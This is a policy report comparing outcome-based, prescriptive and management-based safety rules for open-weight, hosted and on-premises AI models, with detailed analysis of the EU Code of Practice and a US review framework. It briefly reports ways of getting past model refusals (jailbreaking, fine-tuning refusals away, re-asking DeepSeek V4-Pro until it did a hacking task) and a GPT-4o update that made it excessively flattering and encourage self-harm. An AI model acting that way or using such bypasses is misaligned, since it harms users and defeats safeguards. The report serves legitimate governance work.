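# Outcome-Based Safety Standards for Open-Weight, API and On-Premises AI Models

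## Three kinds of safety rule and three ways of deploying a model

An outcome-based safety standard for AI limits the risk a model may pose and lets the developer choose how to stay within that limit. The more familiar kind of rule requires a specific practice, such as monitoring users' requests for signs of misuse. A company that runs its model on its own servers can monitor requests because they all pass through its machines. A company that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, can't see the requests of people who download the weights and run the model on their own computers. An outcome-based standard can apply to both companies by requiring them to keep the risk of a particular harm, such as a biological attack planned with the model's help, below a stated level. The first company might do this by monitoring requests, and the second by keeping certain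 parts of virology out of the training data.

Whether the second method works well enough, and how an outsider could tell, are much harder questions than the contrast suggests.

### Three kinds of rule

Regulators had to choose among kinds of safety rule for food, chemicals and railways long before they did for AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene: planning, acting or output.

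Prescriptive rules govern actions by specifying the equipment or practice to use, as a building code does when it requires a smoke alarm on every floor. An inspector can check compliance by looking for the alarms. The drawback is rigidity, since a builder with a better idea still has to install them.

Outcome-based rules govern the output. For example, American regulators required medicine bottles that children could not open and left the design to the manufacturers. According to The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017), the manufacturers complied with bottles that adults could hardly open either. Some frustrated adults then left the bottles open, which raised the risk of poisoning that the rule was meant to lower. Regulators took years to write a standard that covered both children and adults. The same essay describes how Volkswagen evaded an American limit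 on nitrogen oxide emissions for seven years. A firm that is free to choose its means will look for the cheapest way to pass the test, which may do little to reduce the harm.

Management-based rules govern a firm's planning. Since 1996 the US Department of Agriculture has required meat and poultry processors to list the hazards at each stage of production, identify the points where they can control them, set a limit for each point, monitor it, correct any breach and keep records. The firm chooses the limits and methods, and inspectors can read the plan and take samples. Some management-based rules require only a plan. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that made heavy users of toxic chemicals write plans for using less but did not oblige them to carry the plans out. A firm could fully comply with such a law without reducing the risk. But *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese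 and Crum, 2025) cites studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with such planning laws and less foodborne illness after the food rules took effect.

Coglianese and Lazer argue that the best kind of rule for a problem depends on how easily the government can measure the output and how similar the regulated firms are. An outcome-based rule suits problems where the output is easy to measure, while a prescriptive rule suits similar firms with stable technology. Where the government can neither measure the output nor treat the firms alike, a management-based rule may be the only option.

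Coglianese and Crum put AI in that last position. They argue that general-purpose models serve too many uses and change too fast for fixed designs or uniform performance tests, and that an outside regulator may find the harmful outputs too numerous or too ill-defined to monitor. This is a serious argument against outcome-based standards for AI, and it is strongest against a standard that tries to cover everything a model does. A limit on one named harm is narrower, and Coglianese and Crum accept targeted rules for well-specified risks, such as a required response when a user asks a chatbot for instructions for self-harm.

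However, narrowing the target does not make the harm easier to measure. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) reports that regulators at a Harvard workshop distinguished harms an agency can measure directly, such as smokestack emissions, from rare catastrophes, such as a nuclear meltdown, for which it has to evaluate predictions. If the agency then insists on approving the firm's simulation method, the firm loses much of the freedom that the outcome-based rule promised. The worst harms people fear from AI are also rare catastrophes, so a standard for them would rely on predictions.

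Actual laws combine these kinds of rule. The EU AI Act bans some uses, such as government "social scoring", and requires a continuing risk-management process for high-risk systems. A separate Code of Practice covers the most capable general-purpose models.

### Residual risk, safety margin and equivalence

A safeguard is any measure, inside the model or around it, that makes misuse or failure less likely or less harmful. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. It depends on how the model is deployed as well as on the model itself, so the same weights pose a different residual risk behind a monitored interface than they do as a public download.

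Developers can't observe residual risk directly, so they estimate it. If *L* is the limit and *R* the estimate, the safety margin is *L* − *R*, which leaves room for error and change. The estimate may be wrong at release, or it may become outdated as attackers learn new techniques or users connect the model to new tools.

How wide the margin should be depends on how far the estimate could be off, which differs between deployments. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes its weights. They hold that estimates for open-weight models are more uncertain, because so much depends on whether the safety training survives when other people train the model further. They would also treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted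 one. This lower threshold can be consistent with applying the same risk limit to every deployment, if the same capability produces more risk without a monitored interface around it. In that case, a rule that fixed a single capability score for all deployments would permit more risk from some than from others.

An equivalence claim is a developer's claim that its alternative safety measures leave no more risk than the standard or the usual practice allows. For example, an open-weight developer might claim that filtering its training data protects the public as well as a host's monitoring does. To support the claim, the developer must estimate its own residual risk and compare it with either a fixed limit or the residual risk of the usual practice. Matching the usual practice proves little if that practice is weak, for example if hosts' filters often fail. Both comparisons differ from an assessment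 of marginal risk, which is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible.

### What each deployment leaves the developer

A hosted model runs on the servers of the developer or its cloud partner, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. It is usually not fully open source, since the training data and code tend to stay private. An on-premises model runs under a contract on machines that one customer controls, and its weights do not become public. A bank or a ministry might want this to keep its data on site.

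Nine controls matter most, and the deployment decides which of them the developer keeps.

| Control | Hosted | On-premises | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting users | Yes | Developer vets the customer; the customer vets its own staff | No, once copies circulate |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Yes, on every request | Developer can supply filters; the customer has to keep them on | Developer can publish filters; any user can remove them |
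| Watching for misuse | Yes | Only if the customer shares its logs | No direct view |
| Banning accounts | Yes | Developer can end the contract; only the customer can bar a person | No |
| Patching | Yes, for everyone at once | Developer can send a fix; the customer has to install it | Developer can publish a new version; old copies remain |
| Withdrawing the model | Yes | By contract or an expiring licence; deletion depends on the customer | No |
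| Protecting the weights | Yes, though thieves may succeed | Shared with the customer | No, they are public |
| Shaping the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training refusals | Yes | Yes, but a customer with access to the weights could undo it | Yes, but users can often undo it easily |

A developer can withdraw a hosted model more completely than an open-weight one. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's hosted model GPT-4o excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. A platform such as Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which stops many casual users, but existing copies keep working.

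On-premises deployment is the least documented of the three. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, list seven levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, but do not include a private installation at a customer's site. The developer's control over such an installation depends mostly on who runs the machines. The customer's administrators can switch off any safeguards the developer installs around the model, so those safeguards hold only as long as the customer cooperates or fears the consequences of breaching the contract. Technical measures such as hardware locking, which ties a model to particular secure chips, might provide some protection that the contract cannot, but Casper and colleagues doubt that hardware locking will be practical outside niche uses. The developer does at least know who the customer is and can sue, unlike an open-weight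 developer whose model is downloaded anonymously.

Protecting the weights is the only control that hosting requires and open release does not. A host's estimate of residual risk has to include the chance that someone steals the model and runs it without any safeguards. Each on-premises installation adds another place where the weights could be stolen. An open-weight developer has no theft to prevent, but its estimate has to assume that hostile users have the weights from the day of release. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they judged that security at some companies may not stop sophisticated attackers.

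Only the choice of training data and the training to refuse harmful requests stay with a model wherever it is deployed. The UK AI Security Institute, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), notes that people with access to the weights can often reverse refusal training easily. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, declined a hacking task, the institute's testers got it to comply simply by asking again a few times. Leaving a subject out of the training data seems more durable, since users can't restore a capability the model never learned, but they can still give the model a textbook on that subject.

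### Cases in between

Some hosts sell fine-tuning, which lets customers train the hosted model further on their own examples. The weights stay on the host's servers, and the host can still monitor use, ban customers and withdraw the model. But customers can weaken the model's refusals, much as someone who downloads a model can, and Casper and colleagues list detecting disguised harmful training examples as an unsolved problem. A safety claim about a hosted model is therefore incomplete if it ignores the fine-tuning service.

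Many people use an open-weight model through a third-party company that hosts it, which makes the deployment resemble an API. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (2024) notes that such a company may be able to monitor use much as an application developer can. This control belongs to the host rather than the model's developer, and it covers only people who use the host's service. Someone with bad intentions and enough hardware can download the weights and run the model themselves.

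With a gated download, the developer vets people once, before they receive the weights, and one careless or dishonest recipient can permanently end the developer's control by leaking them. Gating seems more useful as a step towards another form of deployment. Z.AI, citing dual-use risks, first let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then widened access and offered an API, and published the full weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for making such tiers general practice, with release tied to testable safety criteria. Staged release complicates equivalence claims because one model can pass through several deployments in a few months. A claim that held for the API is little evidence that it holds for the download, and publishing the weights cannot be reversed.

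### Why the question presses in late 2026

Open-weight models are now close behind the best closed ones. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute does not extend this result beyond cyber capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise puts the general lag at only several months. A capability that worries the host of a closed model may therefore appear in a downloadable model within months.

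Companies have written their safety practices mostly for hosted models. Tse and colleagues found that a general framework by Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab relied mainly on user identity checks, limits on API inputs and outputs, and oversight of where the model runs to manage moderate risks. A developer loses all of these tools when it publishes the weights.

Developers of open-weight models publish little about their safeguards. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight model families from 2025, each from a different organisation. Six developers mentioned choosing training data for safety, some in no more than three sentences. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported testing what a hostile user could turn the model into by training it further. None mentioned staged release or training designed to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues caution that developers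 may do more than they report, but a regulator can hardly assess an equivalence claim that rests on undescribed safeguards.

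## What the EU Code of Practice fixes and what it leaves to the developer

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice already provides one set of safety rules for hosted, open-weight and on-premises models. It covers only the most capable general-purpose models, which carry what the EU AI Act calls systemic risk, meaning large-scale risks specific to such models. The Act presumes a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting expected the chapter to apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's web edition of the text.

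Article 55 of the Act obliges the developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risk. The Code, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to show that they are doing so, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, will mainly check whether companies that sign the Code are keeping to it. However, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

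### Outcomes, practices and procedures

The chapter contains ten commitments, divided into measures, and centres on a cycle that a developer must complete before release. The developer identifies the risks its model could create, estimates their probability and severity, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the cycle. Every signatory must consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large-scale cyberattacks; manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers; and loss of human control over a model.

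Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. This rule is outcome-based, but most of the other duties are management-based, and some clauses prescribe a practice or a deadline.

| Duty | Kind of rule | What the chapter fixes | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting risk (Commitment 4) | Outcome-based | Risk must be acceptable before release | Where acceptable risk ends, and the safety margin |
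| Safety safeguards (Commitment 5) | Outcome-based | Safeguards must hold up well enough under attack | Which safeguards to use |
| Security of the weights (Commitment 6) | Prescriptive, with substitutes | Security objectives and a listed measure for each | Whether to replace a listed measure |
| Testing (Commitment 3, Appendix 3) | Mostly management-based | State-of-the-art methods; outside evaluators, with exceptions | Which tests to run |
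| Frameworks and reports (Commitments 1 and 7) | Management-based | Contents and due dates | The substance of the plan |
| Responsibilities (Commitment 8) | Management-based | Four roles to assign | Who fills them |
| Serious incidents (Commitment 9) | Prescriptive | Reporting deadlines | The corrective measures |

### Each developer defines acceptable risk

Measure 4.1 leaves the most important number, or at any rate the most important line, to the developer. For each systemic risk, the signatory defines "tiers", which are levels of risk that it recognises by what the model can do. A tier for cyberattacks might begin at the point where a model can break into a well-defended company network without help. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

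- The tiers must refer to the model's capabilities. They may also refer to its tendencies or to estimates of risk.
- They must be measurable.
- At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached, so that the developer has decided in advance what would count as more dangerous.

The signatory then has to justify its claim that these tiers keep the risk acceptable, describe in broad terms the safeguards it would need at each tier, and estimate when it will have a model that reaches the next one. For risks other than the four on the common list, it may use another criterion if tiers do not suit the risk.

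The developer must also leave a safety margin. Under Measure 4.1, the margin has to allow for the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the assessment, that the tests missed some of its abilities, and that attackers get around the safeguards or switch them off. The chapter does not set the size of the margin or require the risk estimate to be a number, since Measure 3.4 accepts a label such as "moderate". A developer that uses labels can't calculate the margin by subtracting the estimate from the limit, so an outsider has to judge from the written justification whether there is any margin.

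If the risk is found to be unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the signatory to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary". A developer can't do this once it has published the weights, so its determination that the risk is acceptable has to remain right for as long as people keep copies. The chapter does not mention this consequence, but it is a further reason to leave a wider safety margin before publishing weights than before opening an API.

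### Choosing safeguards for the deployment

Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "appropriate", which includes being sufficiently robust against attack, "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Its two examples of attacks are jailbreaking, which means wording a request to get past the model's refusals, and fine-tuning the model until it stops refusing.

The phrase about the release strategy probably means that an open-weight developer needs safeguards that still work when someone else has the weights. A developer could also read it as saying that no equivalent to output filters is expected, because anyone with the weights can delete such filters. The first reading fits the rest of the text much better. The purpose of Commitment 5 is to keep risk acceptable, and under a recital on interpretation, signatories are to read every measure in light of the aim of reducing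 systemic risk. The chapter also lists release strategies, and the ease with which attackers can remove a model's guardrails, among the possible sources of risk.

Measure 5.1 lists examples of safeguards, including filtering the training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, limiting an API to vetted users and holding back the weights at first. Signatories do not have to use any particular one, so an open-weight developer does not breach the Code by failing to monitor users' requests if its other safeguards are good enough.

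Appendix 3 describes how the developer should test the model. The testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. They must also check whether the safeguards work as planned, whether anyone has circumvented them, and how likely they are to weaken later. For an open-weight model, a fair test would presumably include fine-tuning. If testers only asked the model forbidden questions, the developer would learn little about how well its safeguards work against someone who has the weights.

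The requirements for monitoring after release are similarly flexible. Measure 3.5 lists privacy-preserving logs of a model's use, which suit a host. It also lists bug bounties, incident forms, and watching public forums and known malware for signs of misuse, all of which an open-weight developer can do. That developer will still see much less than a host, and the chapter sets no minimum for how much a developer has to see.

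Recital (f) states the outcome-based idea most clearly. In it, the signatories agree that if developers can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes through alternative means" that are also more efficient, those means should count as advancing the state of the art and merit consideration for wider adoption. This is close to an equivalence claim as defined earlier. But recitals guide the reading of a legal text without creating duties or rights, and this one does not specify who judges the demonstration, what evidence is enough or what the alternative is compared with. As worded, it also does not help a developer whose alternative is equally safe but costs more, which may well be the case for tamper-resistant training of open-weight models.

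Under Measure 10.1, a signatory that relies on an unusual method must keep a record of why it chose that method and give the record to the AI Office on request.

### Replacing a security measure

Commitment 6 covers the theft and unauthorised release of models, and is the only part of the chapter that sets out how a signatory can substitute its own measure for a listed one. The signatory defines a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers it intends to withstand. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats", which Samwald and colleagues define as attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. Appendix 4 lists security objectives, each with at least one measure. Measure 6.2 lets a signatory replace a listed measure, for instance because of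 how its computer systems are built, if the alternative achieves the same objective. The signatory must justify the replacement in its report to the AI Office.

One objective is to prevent unauthorised copying of the weights to devices the company does not manage. The listed measure is to control access on every device that stores the weights and to raise an alert when someone copies them to an outside device. Suppose a developer whose storage system can't raise such alerts proposes instead to keep the weights in a sealed cluster. The cluster's only outgoing connection is limited to one megabit per second, which is enough to send text to users but very slow for copying a model. If the weights take up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits, an intruder would need eight million seconds, or about 93 days, to copy them all.

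This limit may not be enough on its own, because the attackers in the Code's definition have several months, and an intruder who went unnoticed could complete the theft in that time. The developer could cut the limit to a tenth, which would stretch the theft to about two and a half years, but its service might become too slow to sell. It could instead keep the original limit and have someone check each week that the data leaving the cluster matches the text that users received. It would also need locked rooms and disabled ports, since limiting the connection speed doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a drive. With these additions, the developer has a reasonable case that it meets the objective without installing the listed measure.

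A claim like this is fairly easy to assess because the objective is narrow and the chapter describes the attacker. Measure 5.1 has no comparably narrow objective and does not describe an attacker. Its standard, "sufficiently robust", depends on how much risk the developer has decided to accept, so a reviewer of a claim about data filtering would first have to decide what counts as sufficient. Appendix 4 already answers that question for weight security.

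The security duties cover a model until its weights are publicly available or securely deleted. An on-premises model meets neither condition, so the duties seem to still apply at the customer's site. For example, Appendix 4 lists a secure register of every device that holds the weights, which would have to include the customer's machines. It also lists hardware that protects the weights while the model runs, which could matter more at a customer's site than at the developer's own. But the chapter mentions on-premises access only as a way for outside evaluators to examine a model. It does not explain how a developer should divide the security work with a bank or ministry that runs the machines.

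### When the weights need no protection

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. This exemption is based on marginal risk, while the rest of the chapter concentrates on the risk from the model itself.

The exemption makes one company's duties depend on another company's release. If open-weight models reach the level of leading closed models within months, as the UK AI Security Institute found for hacking skills, a host could lose its security duties for last year's model because a competitor released a better open-weight one. The wording does not require the open-weight model to be safe or settle how to compare models with different strengths. A hosted model could be worse than an open-weight one at programming but better at virology, so a thief interested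 in virology would still gain a lot by stealing it.

The security duties also end when a developer publishes its own weights. This saves open-weight developers a large expense, but Commitment 4 still requires them to determine before publication that the risk is acceptable with the weights available to everyone. The Code's security exemption is separate from the Act's exemption for open-source models.

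### Similarly safe or safer models

Appendix 2 offers a shortcut to developers whose new model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of Anthropic training its Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models at the same time. If the company can show that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet similar safeguards, it may be able to use Opus as the reference for Sonnet.

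The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have completed the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. There must also be no other good reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
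- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all the relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error or minor gains that do not materially raise the risk.
- No known difference between the models, including differences in their safeguards, would materially increase the risk, and there is no other reasonable ground to expect an increase.

If a model qualifies, its developer does not need independent external evaluators. If it qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer also does not have to update the model's report every six months.

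This test works badly for comparing an open-weight model with a hosted one. The developer must have "sufficient visibility" into the reference model. The appendix assumes such visibility only for the developer's own models and for models where the developer has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. An open-weight developer will not have the weights of a rival's hosted model. It could compare its downloadable model with its own API version, but the claim would usually fail the third condition, because publishing the weights removes safeguards that the API relied on.

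A model would also fail the benchmark condition if its capability scores had risen by more than a minor amount, even if better safeguards left it with less residual risk than the earlier model. Appendix 2 therefore suits similar models with similar safeguards, and is of little use for an equivalence claim.

If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because of a serious incident, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the parts of the assessment it had skipped. The second model can stay on the market during that time. This is tolerable for a hosted model, because the host can tighten its filters in the meantime, but people can keep downloading an open-weight model throughout those six months, and the developer can't recall their copies.

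### What every signatory has to do

The procedures vary much less between deployments. Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The report must compare the model's risk when safeguards are in place with its risk when testers draw out its full abilities. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the Office can see more than the scores. A signatory acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. Signatories must update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions.

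Independent external evaluators must also test the model, unless it qualifies as similarly safe or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. Samwald and colleagues give a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. A developer that finds nobody does not have to cancel the release, but it must count the missing evidence as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

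The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. These deadlines are the same for every deployment, but the clock for the first report starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that hosts its model might learn this from its logs. An open-weight developer may have to wait for a police report or a newspaper article, so it can report months after the event and still comply.

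Even purely organisational duties are open to interpretation. Commitment 8 requires signatories to assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, which explains how to interpret this one commitment and includes a detailed checklist. The meaning of "acceptable" risk probably needs more explanation than the allocation of these responsibilities.

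### Developers who do not sign

A developer that stays outside the Code must show that it meets the Act by "alternative adequate means". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this means reporting its measures to the AI Office and explaining how they satisfy the Act, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. The FAQ adds that the developer can expect more requests for information and for access to test its models, because the Office will know less about how the developer works. The Office made its first formal requests to model developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

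Meta is the clearest case. In a post quoted by Mondaq, Joel Kaplan, its director of international affairs, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the Code, and Meta is not on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta does have its own risk framework, the Frontier AI Framework. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compared several developers' frameworks with the Code's measures, including version 1.1 of Meta's, dated four days before Kaplan's post. Meta could start a gap analysis from a comparison like this.

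xAI is a different case, and it is easy to get wrong. The company signed the Safety and Security chapter and declined the other two, so it needs alternative means for transparency and copyright. For systemic risk it has accepted the same commitments as OpenAI or Google.

The list also lacks DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba, another Chinese developer of open-weight models. Any of their models that fall under Article 55 would also need alternative means of compliance. The gap analysis could therefore matter more for open-weight models than for hosted ones. It compares a developer's measures with the Code's, and GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* confirms that the Code informs how the Commission assesses the alternatives. But the Code does not set a common level of risk. A developer outside it can show that it tests, documents and reports as thoroughly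 as a signatory, but cannot show that it reaches the same level of safety, because signatories do not share one.

### Two compliant developers, two levels of risk

Suppose two signatories each plan to publish the weights of a model that scores 60 out of 100 on the same test of practical virology. Developer A considers a model too dangerous to publish without further safeguards at a score of 50, and Developer B sets that threshold at 80. Each subtracts ten points as a safety margin, so A acts at 40 and B at 70. A therefore has to add safeguards or keep its weights private, while B can publish immediately. Both have measurable tiers, a safety margin and a tier that the model has not reached, yet the public faces more risk from B.

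The chapter limits this freedom by requiring B to justify its line, use state-of-the-art methods and, in most cases, let outside evaluators test the model. The AI Office can reject a poor justification, because the duty in Article 55 binds B whatever its own framework allows. These checks would probably catch a developer that set its line absurdly high. They are less likely to settle a dispute between two lines that each have some expert support, which seems the more likely kind of dispute.

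Developers differ in how they assess risk, even before they decide how much to accept. GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare across developers because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. It also finds that developers have concentrated on standard external deployment and given less consistent attention to other settings, such as programmes that give trusted users special access. If real developers don't use the same test, as A and B did in the example, the AI Office can't easily tell which of them accepts more risk.

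Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little power over. Companies decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and she says nothing compels them to disclose these as decisions. That is slightly overstated for signatories, who must justify their risk tiers and keep a record of key decisions for the Office. But these records do not make the decisions public or comparable. An open letter summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the most demanding obligations depend on what developers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

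Defenders of the Code can answer that common tiers would be premature. Recital (f) calls finding the most effective safety methods "an evolving challenge", and another accepts that the scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment of some systemic risks. A limit written in 2025 might have rested on a benchmark that became too easy for models within a year. It could also have led companies to train for the test, much as Volkswagen engineered its cars for the emissions test. The drafters seem to have had a similar worry about fixed indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) left out key performance indicators, strengthened the reporting commitments instead and warned readers not to expect indicators in the final text.

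On this view, the AI Office can learn from developers' different tiers. It receives the reports, sees which justifications are sound and can propose changes when it reviews the Code, which it has promised to do at least every two years. Shared templates may also make developers' approaches more similar. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, released a sample framework that any company can copy, with sections on accepting risk and on similarly safe models.

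This is a good reason to avoid a single permanent limit for something as poorly understood as loss of control, but a much weaker reason to let every developer choose its own test, baseline and reporting format. The Office could standardise those and still let each company set its own limit. B's limit of 80 would then be directly comparable with A's limit of 50, and B would have to explain the difference. Until the Office does this, a developer that claims its open-weight safeguards are as good as a host's monitoring can choose both the test and the pass mark.

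## Exemptions for open models and how they differ from equivalence

A developer that doesn't sign the EU's Code of Practice keeps its duties under the AI Act and has to show that it meets them by other means. An exemption removes a duty because of how the developer releases its model. Neither arrangement requires an open-weight developer to monitor requests it can't see, so the two are easy to confuse, but they can lead to very different levels of risk.

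Suppose a law requires developers to filter out requests for help with making nerve agents. An open-weight developer can't run the filter on copies that other people download. To accommodate such developers, the legislature could exempt open-weight models altogether. It could instead limit the duty to what the developer controls, so that the developer must filter requests on its own chat service but not on downloaded copies. Or it could rewrite the duty as an outcome, by capping how much the model may raise a person's chance of carrying out a nerve agent attack. The developer could then meet the cap by leaving the relevant chemistry out of the training data.

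Only the outcome-based rule can stop a release. If training the model without the chemistry doesn't lower the risk enough, the developer has to find a better safeguard or keep the weights private. Under the other two rules, the developer can publish the model however much information about nerve agents it contains. Limiting the duty to what the developer controls has almost the same effect as an exemption for this harm, because an attacker would use a downloaded copy, which the developer doesn't control.

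### What the EU exempts

Article 53(2) of the AI Act exempts the developers of some open models from documentation duties. As a rough guide, the Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to models that can generate language, images or video and were trained with more than 10^23 operations. The Act presumes systemic risk at 100 times that amount. The table follows *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*, a guide by the law firm Slaughter and May, and includes a matching exemption from Article 54.

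| Duty | Open model without systemic risk | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Exempt | Applies |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Applies | Applies |

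To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on using the model, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines, which are not legally binding, exclude licences that allow only research or non-commercial use. They also exclude licences that require companies above a certain number of users to get a separate licence, as Meta's Llama licences do at 700 million monthly users. The licence may require attribution, and the developer may verify users for safety reasons if it does not discriminate unfairly.

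The developer also can't make money from the model. Under a recital of the Act, this includes charging a price, providing paid technical support and some uses of personal data. The European Commission's FAQ still listed the same main conditions in April 2026.

None of these conditions concerns how dangerous the model is. Two developers could publish equally capable weights, one under a fully open licence and the other under a licence that bars commercial use. Only the first would be exempt, even though neither licence would stop a criminal from misusing the weights.

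The reasoning behind the exemption is close to an equivalence argument. The documentation duties exist to make models transparent, and as Slaughter and May explain, models with public weights and architecture tend to be fairly transparent already. The copyright duties still apply because weights reveal little about the data used to train them. However, the Act presumes equivalence without requiring developers to demonstrate it. That presumption is generous, given that Casper and colleagues found little about safeguards in open-weight developers' documentation.

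A similar presumption would not make sense for systemic risk, because publishing the weights may help outsiders study a model but does not make an attack with it less likely. Developers of models with systemic risk must therefore meet every duty, whatever the licence. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the computing threshold or learning that they will, and they can argue that their model is less capable than the most advanced ones. If the Commission agrees, the additional duties end.

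Article 53(2) does not remove any duty to prevent catastrophic misuse, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models impose no such duty below the systemic-risk level and the exemption does not apply above it.

A larger gap concerns people who modify a model. Under the guidelines, someone who trains a model further takes on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^24. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that removing a model's refusals takes far less computing power than this, and sometimes only minutes. Someone who does so is therefore very unlikely to become a provider. If the law gives the original developer any safety duty, the developer has to anticipate the change before publishing the model.

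### The American review framework

Journalists reported a much broader exemption in August 2026. President Trump had signed an executive order on AI's catastrophic risks in June, and on 4 August White House staff showed companies a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models before release. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed-source models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes the same exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy.

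The reports differ on whether the exemption covers foreign models. Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, describes an exemption for open-weight models made by American companies, while Axios describes one for open models in general. The difference may matter little in practice. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) explains that the framework depends on companies wanting good relations with the US government, and that Chinese developers have little reason to submit their models.

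During the 30-day review, a company must store the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who uses it. An open-weight developer could do all of this, because before release it holds the only copies of the weights and can secure them as well as a host can. The exemption therefore can't be justified by saying that open developers can't comply. They arguably need the review more, because unlike a host, they can't withdraw a model if they discover a problem after release.

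White House officials seem to have had doubts about the exemption within days. *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), published by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, summarises a WIRED report that the framework would probably extend to open models in the following months, once those models matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Some officials feared a double standard. If only closed models could get government approval, companies might avoid open models even where they were cheaper, so the exemption could hurt the developers it was meant to help. Officials also recognised that up to 30 days of testing could slow development.

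The reported change would make coverage depend on capability, much as the EU's exemption excludes models with systemic risk. It would still use the same capability level for both kinds of model, whereas Tse and colleagues would treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level.

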